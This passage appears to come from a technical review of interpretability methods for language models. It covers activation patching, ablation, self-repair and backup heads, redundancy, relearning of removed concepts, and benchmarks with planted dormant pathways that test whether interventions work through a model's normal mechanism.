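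Rescaling saves the genuine direction, but it saves the spurious one as well. Because the output reads only one direction, every direction that affects it at all has the same connected part, apart from its length and sign. Working out the outputs for both gives:

| Direction patched | Full direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, $(0,0,1)$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
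| Sum of first two, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The spurious direction does better than the genuine one without rescaling and ties with it after rescaling, so the split cannot distinguish them in this network. The reply's general point therefore holds, although its number depends on the length. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where $W_{\text{out}}$ has 768 outputs and different directions can have very different connected parts.

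Wu and colleagues think the problem goes beyond this example. Earlier layers determine how activations vary across inputs, and there is no reason to expect that variation to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. A good representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part. This is a fair objection to treating a disconnected part as evidence of a problem by itself. It has less force against the GPT-2 results, where the question was how much of the effect remained without that part.

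Their next objection concerns the choice of axes. We can describe the same hidden state using $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ in place of the first two units. In this description, the network computes $x - x + x$. One channel carries the input forward, a second cancels it and the third carries it again. Patching the first channel raises the output by 4, to 5, and patching the second lowers it by 4, to −3. Nothing in the mathematics makes this description worse than the original, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct explanation.

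Makelov and colleagues had already conceded this about the small network, where another rotation makes the supposedly spurious direction the carrier. The other two axes are then a disconnected direction and a dormant one, and the third unit is a mixture of those two, so it has swapped roles with the supposedly spurious direction. But they argue that in a real transformer the equivalent rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of attention heads, and there is independent evidence that these components do different jobs. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain two strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

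For GPT-2, they have the stronger argument, mainly because the effect appears even when the MLP layer's weights are random. If the layer really contained two opposed signals about name order, training would presumably have put them there. The argument does assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. A researcher who doubts that can still hold that the MLP direction takes part in the computation and that something else normally cancels its contribution.

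Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 effect is large enough to matter. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream, and they got about the same MLP result when they repeated the experiment. They regard 4 percent as a null result. They add that the percentage decrease in logit difference can be large when the model's output has barely changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent, but the model gives the same answer with almost the same confidence.

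That criticism of the measure is correct, but GPT-2 started at odds of about 33 to 1 on the right name, not near even. A decrease of 46.7 percent lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one layer. Requiring flipped predictions is also a harsh standard for a single component when several contribute to the same behavior. In the reply, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head of layer 8 separately and flipped no predictions with any of them, though earlier research had found that two of those heads carry the name-order signal. By the standard they apply to the MLP layer, those two heads would not matter either.

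Their criticism of the fact experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a way to produce one particular answer. A simple causal model that returns the source's answer fits any such success, and the directions would probably not work for other facts. This weakens the experiments as a test of DAS, since a careful user would train on many facts and test on new ones. The criticism does not affect the algebra that connects patches to edits.

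Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues say that such an effect, if well established, would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure, and that a method for studying networks ought to find it. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn what a network could do under intervention, but determining whether a direction is a driver requires knowing what its normal variation does. The evidence suggests that this variation does very little in the MLP layer.

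### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

The patched states in these examples are ones that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Christopher Potts (a co-author of the reply) and two colleagues work out when this matters. Nearly all interventions produce such states, so this alone can't be a reason to reject one. Suppose a network's states fill a disc of radius $r$. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, we get $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. The researchers also found that three common methods moved activations away from their usual distribution: adding a difference of averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

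A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a matrix $W$ sends a change $n$ to zero, then $W(h + n) = Wh$, so the rest of the computation is unchanged. A departure is also harmless if later layers depend only on a value's sign and the patch changes only its size.

Whether a departure is harmless also depends on what the experiment is meant to show. In the three-unit network, patching along the spurious direction produced $(3, 2, 1)$, whereas an actual input of 5 produces $(5, 0, 5)$. The difference is $(-2, 2, -4)$, and its effects on the output cancel. The departure is therefore harmless if the claim is that the patched network gives the same output as it would for an input of 5, but it rules out using the result to claim that the second unit normally carries the input, since that unit is zero on every input.

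A departure is harmful when it switches on a dormant pathway in a way that affects the conclusion. Grant and colleagues show that a plain difference of averages can do this, so the problem is not limited to trained directions. Their example has a state of four numbers and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
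\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Class A has two possible states, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. The first activates only $u_1$ and the second only $u_2$. Class B also has two, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and neither activates any unit, so no normal state activates $u_3$.

The average of class A minus the average of class B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to either B state changes the answer to "A". The change goes entirely through $u_3$, a dormant pathway, for the first B state, and through $u_1$, which class A normally uses, for the second. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes and could not tell them apart.

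On all four normal states, the dot product with the difference vector lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the vector to the first B state raises it to 0.75, which is a warning sign. If we add only two thirds as much, to reach 0.5, $u_3$ stays at zero and the answer remains "B". Keeping the dot product within its normal range would therefore have prevented the false success here, though it can't do so in general. Grant and colleagues use a different check, which moves the patched state to the nearest point between the two A states. The answer goes back to "B" there too, but the check proves less than it seems to, because that point is the average of the two A states, and the network classifies that average as "B".

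The researchers also tried to keep patched states close to normal ones during training, by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of normal states with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought patched states closer to normal ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions trained with a version of the term also transferred better to classes left out of training. Patched states closer to normal ones are less likely to activate a dormant pathway, but the researchers acknowledge that closeness does not rule it out.

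Some harmful departures have no visible effect in the setting where the experimenter tests them. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", and a number $c$ that stands for the context. The network now gives the answer with the highest score, and "A" wins ties:

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1.$$

Steering the first B state activates $u_3$ at 0.5, as before. "A" and "B" then both score 0.25, while "C" scores $c - 0.5$. If $c$ is at most 0.75, the network answers "A" and the intervention appears to have worked. Above 0.75, it answers "C". On normal states $u_3$ is zero, so the network can't answer "C" unless $c$ exceeds 1.25, though the paper uses a more cautious limit of 1. When $c$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the intervention therefore produces an answer that the network would not give on any normal state in that context.

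In the same way, a steering vector that makes a chat model refuse in every test conversation might have a quite different effect in an untested one. No one can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the altered states depart from normal ones in the dimensions that later layers use.

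## The case that ablation hides directions the model uses

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way to patching, because removing a direction may barely change the output even when that direction helps produce the behavior on every ordinary input. This can happen through redundancy, where another route already carries enough of the signal before the ablation, or through self-repair, where a later component changes its output because of the ablation.

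### Redundancy and self-repair in small examples

Suppose two directions contribute to refusal. Their projections are $a$ and $b$, both 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model's tendency to refuse is

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b).$$

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, $a$ ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, $b$ ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
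| Harmful prompt, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt, steered along $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless prompt, steered along $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These two directions produce every refusal in this model, yet each one passes the steering test and fails the single-ablation test.

A dormant direction gives the same pair of results as a redundant driver. Steering along it changes the output, but ablating it does nothing because its projection was already near zero. To tell the two apart, we can ablate $b$ first and then ablate $a$. The second ablation stops the refusal if $a$ is a redundant driver and has no effect if $a$ is dormant. This test only works if the experimenter already knows about $b$.

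Self-repair works differently. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with a component $x$ that copies an input $u$, and a later component $f$ that reacts when $x$ is missing:

$$y = x + f.$$

As long as $x$ matches $u$, $f$ stays at 0. If an intervention changes $x$, $f$ switches to the value of $u$.

If $u = 3$, the intact model has $x = 3$, $f = 0$ and $y = 3$. Setting $x$ to zero raises $f$ to 3, so $y$ is still 3. The direct effect of the ablation is −3 and its total effect is 0.

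We can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by freezing the rest of the model during ablation. If we hold $f$ at its ordinary value of 0 while ablating $x$, the output falls to 0, revealing the effect of $x$. Holding $b$ at its ordinary value while ablating $a$ does not reveal an effect, because $b$ was already at 1. Comparing direct and total effects can therefore expose self-repair, but detecting redundancy requires ablating both routes.

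### Overdetermination and preemption

Most causal tests in interpretability rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. In its simplest form, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that this idea leads researchers to systematically miss certain causes when they intervene on one component at a time.

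In philosophers' standard example of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The function $\min(1, a+b)$ has the same structure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that a change in behavior after an intervention can be evidence that a component has a role, but the absence of a change need not be evidence that it has none.

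In *preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. Mueller places backup components in this category because the active component keeps the backup from having an effect. He expects ordinary ablation to find the active component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because ablating the active component has no measurable effect when the backup fully replaces it, as the self-repair example shows.

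Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives a version with quantities. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Bob's death depends on Julie's act and not on Jane's. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, the death depends on neither act, because two half doses are also lethal. Whether the death depends on Julie's act therefore changes with the alternative we compare it against, even though the actual poisoning is the same.

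An ablation also requires choosing a replacement value. For example, if the output is $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, setting $b$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, but setting it to an average of 0.5 leaves the output at 1.

The choice also makes a large difference in real models, though a null result doesn't always mean the test missed something. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered when it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent. Giving them the values they had on other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a constant that the model needed, but their normal variation did not help choose the answer, so the null result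 was right and the zero ablation result was misleading.

Under Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which Dyrkolbotn sets out, the cause in a simple case of overdetermination is the smallest set of variables whose joint change would alter the outcome. In $\min(1, a+b)$ with both at 1, that set is $\{a, b\}$, so each is part of the cause. But the definition still excludes Jane from the cause when Julie could have given no dose, since changing Julie's dose alone would save Bob. Dyrkolbotn objects and prefers to count anything that contributed as a cause.

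The definition is hard to apply to networks because it requires testing combinations of components, and $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. As a partial remedy that needs fewer tests, Mueller suggests ablating a component where it is active and also injecting its activation where it is not. That would find both $a$ and $b$, but it would also admit dormant directions, which affect the output when injected but don't contribute to normal runs.

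### Does the argument apply to networks?

A network's activations and logits vary continuously, unlike a bottle, which is either broken or whole. If the output were $a + b$, ablating either direction would reduce it, and an ordinary test would find both. Mueller grants that several causes of one effect in a network will often add up this way. He also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

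He replies that continuous networks can still have plateaus. A second neuron may add little to a response that the first has nearly saturated. Researchers also turn continuous effects into binary ones when they keep only the components whose effect exceeds a threshold.

The choice of outcome can also create a plateau. Suppose the refusal score is $a + b$, with no upper limit, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 1. With $a = b = 1$, ablating either direction alone halves the score but doesn't change any refusals. An experimenter who only counted refusals would see no effect, even though the logits would show that the two directions contribute equally. This is a reason to report both refusals and logits, especially in studies of values, where researchers often classify whole answers as harmful or harmless, honest or deceptive.

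The argument is weaker for directions than for individual components. Many heads and neurons can write along the same direction, so removing one may do little while removing the direction does a lot. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this for a feature that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling a single unit that carried the feature changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the units and recommends ablating the direction, which removes the feature from all of them at once. Ablation could still hide the role of a value direction if the model has a second route that runs along a different direction or bypasses the place where the experimenter intervenes.

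### The discovery of backup heads

Researchers first saw self-repair in a language model while tracing how GPT-2 Small solves the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the three name mover heads that copy the right name to the output. Other types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so the team disabled all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names.

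The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The team then remeasured each remaining head's direct effect on the output and found that some heads now did what the name movers had done. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later found that single ablation ranks these heads only slightly better than chance, so their importance was hard to see in advance. The backup heads may not account for the whole recovery, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes apparent repair on this task to heads that already opposed the right name in the intact model.

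The discovery also changed how Wang and colleagues evaluated circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. The usual standard was *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model when everything else is disabled. If a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds when either one works, each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, so a researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other.

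They therefore added *completeness*. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the proposed circuit and $K$ any set of components in $C$. The circuit is complete if

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every choice of $K$. With two identical circuits, removing the known one leaves $C$ with nothing while $M$ still performs the task, and the gap exposes the missing circuit.

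In GPT-2 Small, the full circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better circuit. Removing heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The full circuit passed that test, but a deliberate search for damaging removals found gaps of up to 3.09 logits between it and the model, so even the circuit with the known backups was incomplete.

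Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Repair across whole layers

McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

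For each prompt, the researchers measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured all the contributions again. Because an ablation might also disrupt later layers, they expected it to lower the logit at least as much as losing the layer's direct contribution would, but for most prompts and layers the logit fell by less.

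In the examples that *The Hydra Effect* examined closely, ablating the attention heads of one layer made those of a later layer contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the *Hydra effect*. Later MLP layers had been suppressing the preferred answer, and they suppressed it less once the ablation had weakened it.

Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The combined response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92 percent of its variance. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs rather than the attention heads. At every layer past the thirteenth, the repair was incomplete.

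It is still unclear why models tolerate ablation. Layers aren't ablated in normal use, so this tolerance seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components, which would favor models that can still work when this happens.

### Repair head by head

Whole layers are large targets, and facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text in several model families. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

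$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model repaired almost nothing, and on others it did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation.

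Part of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

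Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. Ablating the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Normalization alone repairs 0.19 of the missing 0.5, although the stream shrank by about 2 percent.

The type of ablation affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 percent when they used its average output, and 100 percent when they used zero. Zeroing a direction's projection also shortens the activation at that point, so the same effect may occur in tests of value directions.

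Rushing and Nanda credit normalization with around 30 percent, which shows that the mechanism matters but does not measure how much. They calculated the figure as a share of the head's direct effect, though they sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. They used only the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most, and capped each token's value between 0 and 100 percent because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They note in their appendix that the figure could partly mean that normalization repairs more than the entire direct effect in about 30 percent of cases.

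They also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Many of these neurons had been making the correct token less likely and did so less strongly after the ablation. The most important neurons varied from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that partly cancelled out, so adding up only the top few would overstate the neurons' net contribution to the repair.

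Some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation rather than a function the model has learned. An ablation can put the model in a state it was never trained to handle. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were built to repair themselves, but became more cautious when they found that normalization contributes to self-repair.

Their more substantive explanation is that several layers can perform the same task, and each acts only if the task still needs doing. The backup name movers do move names on other text, and on IOI sentences when given the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive. But self-repair did not seem to occur for heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, so the explanation can't cover every component.

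### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair on the IOI task changes with model size. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the point where the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

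The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, regained about 0.55 logits and performed slightly better than before the ablation. The largest, with 12 billion, regained only about 0.12, so most of the damage reached the output. A second model family showed the same trend. A null result from a small model may therefore be weak evidence about a larger one, though these findings come from one task, and current frontier models have far more than 12 billion parameters.

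The same study gives some evidence that repair also occurs when components are degraded but not removed. The researchers stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, which left the heads running but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Models can also recover from damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, misspelled or replaced parts of prompts and studied the cases where the model still answered correctly. They used five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, plus small transformers they had trained only on undamaged number sequences. They copied activations from the undamaged run into the damaged one to locate the recovery.

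In the early layers, these copies mattered most at the damaged positions. In later layers, they mattered more at the undamaged positions, and finally at the position where the model predicts its answer. The small transformers could recover without having been trained on damaged input. Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it, because the damage comes from outside the network.

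One of their ablations also gave an ambiguous null result. Disabling up to all eight attention heads in a single layer of a small transformer barely changed its accuracy on damaged sequences, on average across layers. They conclude that recovery does not depend on the heads of any one layer. The result is consistent with recovery being spread over many layers, but also with several layers each being able to do it alone. Only ablating several layers together could distinguish these explanations.

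### How much redundancy do models have?

Backup heads are a case of preemption. Evidence for simultaneous overdetermination is harder to find, partly because researchers use "redundancy" for several different things. It helps to compare the effect of ablating two parts together with the sum of their separate effects. If $y = \min(1, a+b)$ and both parts are at 1, ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers $y$ by 1, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. If the behavior needs both parts, as in $y = \min(a, b)$, ablating either one or both lowers $y$ by 1, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

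*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells, ablating features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper interprets this as redundancy. The features do overlap in what they affect, but if they compensated for each other's loss, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. These figures therefore do not suggest that single ablations missed important features.

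Yavuz's second experiment tested combinations exhaustively in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model ranked the intermediate answer, "France", above "Paris". Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

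Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened much more often when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for lower confidence after seeing some of the results.

This shows that the set of neurons that can change an answer isn't unique. In $\min(1, a+b)$, disturbing either route alone leaves the answer intact, but here disturbing either subset changed it, so testing one subset at a time would have found both. The neurons' effects were also close to additive. On average, a subset's effect was about 80 percent of the sum of its members' separate effects. This fits Mueller's own expectation that causes in networks mostly add up, at least for neurons that Yavuz had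 selected largely for their individual effects.

A single task can also have more than one whole circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task. The model reads a short sequence of words, then unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the word that followed the first time. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and repeated each extraction three times with new words.

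In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for equally common words shared only 38 percent of the connections found in either, and circuits for words of different frequency shared 37 percent. Yet these differences hardly affected what the circuits did. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers added connections found for only one frequency group to the core that all groups shared, those connections improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on the group they came from.

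The method can detect real differences. The team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and found circuits that differed in both structure and function. But different circuits for two kinds of prompt are weak evidence of different mechanisms until someone tests each circuit on the other kind. The same is true when researchers find different components behind honesty in two sets of prompts.

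But these 75 circuits overlap in a core that the model needs, and differ mostly in which of many helpful but dispensable connections the search happened to keep. If they were independent routes, the model would still perform the task after losing one. Instead, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, removed each circuit, and ran the same search on what was left. The circuits found in the second search performed close to zero. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit for that concept, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

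Redundancy could explain why an ablation fails, but researchers have to test for it in each behavior rather than assume it. They can test whether it protects refusal by removing several refusal directions together.

### Relearning after removal

A model can also regain a concept through further training, which is easy to confuse with self-repair. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ranked the neurons of models trained to label names in text by how strongly they responded to place names, and permanently set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

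In DistilBERT, a small language model, the F1 score for labeling names (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had moved towards earlier layers, often to neurons that had originally responded to similar concepts.

The evidence is less clear for DistilGPT2, another small model, where removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons. If the random neurons mattered more to the task, the model's recovery is weaker evidence about the concept. With continued training, the randomly pruned model also recovered fully.

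Self-repair happens within a single run, with the weights fixed, and recurs in the same way on the same input. Relearning changes the weights through training on new data, so it cannot explain why an ablation had no effect in a single run. It does affect how long a successful removal lasts. A developer who deletes a harmful concept and then trains the model further has to test for that concept again, and should look beyond the layer that originally held it.

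## How often interventions work by routes the model does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the output through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues doubted that this happens often enough to matter. Neither group could count the cases, because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network worked by the model's normal route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added dormant pathways to language models so that they would know which interventions relied on one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effect of a learned direction in unmodified models with the effect of patching the whole state that contains it.

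### Planting a pathway

Liu and Chen tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In the verb task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with a singular or plural verb. In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The prompts come in pairs, and an intervention succeeds if it makes the model switch from one prompt's answer to the other's.

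A planted unit sits in an MLP layer two or four layers after the place where the experimenter intervenes. If $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized input to that layer at the last token and $u$ is a direction, the unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u\cdot\tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{benchmark prompts}}(u\cdot\tilde{x}) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. Suppose the benchmark prompts never push $u\cdot\tilde{x}$ above 4, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 4.5, so the unit outputs zero on every prompt and the model behaves exactly as before. If an intervention pushes $u\cdot\tilde{x}$ to 5.5, the unit switches on. Liu and Chen set its strength so that going one standard deviation past the threshold moves the logit difference by about 3.

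They planted 24 units at a time. Half had a $u$ along which ordinary activations vary a lot, so an intervention could trigger them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half had a $u$ along which activations barely vary, as in Makelov and colleagues' construction. The units came in four families:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly to the output.
- *Hijack* pathways drive one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
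- *Distributed* pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each one within its ordinary range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible in the sense that they push individual neurons outside their ordinary range. In-range pathways are not.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and again with them off. They called it a *wrong-mechanism success* if it succeeded with the pathways on and the answer flipped back with them off. They called it *pathway-dominated* if the planted pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. The whole benchmark has 1,405,500 interventions and 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, place and pathway family.

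### Why distance from normal activations is a poor guide

If a patched state looks unlike any state the model normally produces, that is an obvious warning sign that the intervention may work by a route the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* used measures of this difference, but also argued that many such differences are harmless. Liu and Chen tested several such measures, including the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural one.

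They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, the nearest-neighbor distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and pathway family. These scores are below 0.5 because the wrong-mechanism successes, which relied on a planted pathway, tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the distance never scored above 0.62.

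A plausible reason, Liu and Chen suggest, is that many planted units push towards the answer the experimenter wants, so a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to produce it. Without that push, an intervention often has to move the state further. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, distance was somewhat better at flagging the pathway-dominated ones, scoring 0.53 to 0.80 on the gender task, but researchers don't normally base claims about mechanisms on failed interventions.

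### Testing the later layers instead

Their alternative looks at what happens after the patch. They call it *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), and it needs only the model and a set of ordinary prompts:

1. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, record the range of values it takes at the last token on ordinary prompts, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, $LD$.
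3. Run it again, but force every later neuron to stay within the range recorded for that answer. Call the new logit difference $LD_{\text{clamped}}$.
4. Calculate how much of the decision disappeared, as a share of the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median ordinary } |LD|}.$$

If an intervention produces a logit difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical difference is 4, the HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Neurons outside their ordinary range therefore contributed 4 to the logit difference, as much as the total in a typical run.

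Clamping each neuron separately cannot detect a pathway that keeps every neuron in range. For those, Liu and Chen added a step that first moves each layer's activations towards the natural activations nearest to them, and then clamps. The AUROCs for picking out wrong-mechanism successes were:

| Model and task | Distance, all families | HPC, visible pathways | HPC, in-range pathways | HPC with extra step, in-range pathways |
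|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small, verb | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
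| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores on visible pathways partly follow from how the label was defined. Liu and Chen defined it by switching units off, and clamping a silent unit to its ordinary range, which is zero, does almost the same thing. They therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. On that test the extra step helped in most settings, but the detector was still close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

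Small differences in this table mean little. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

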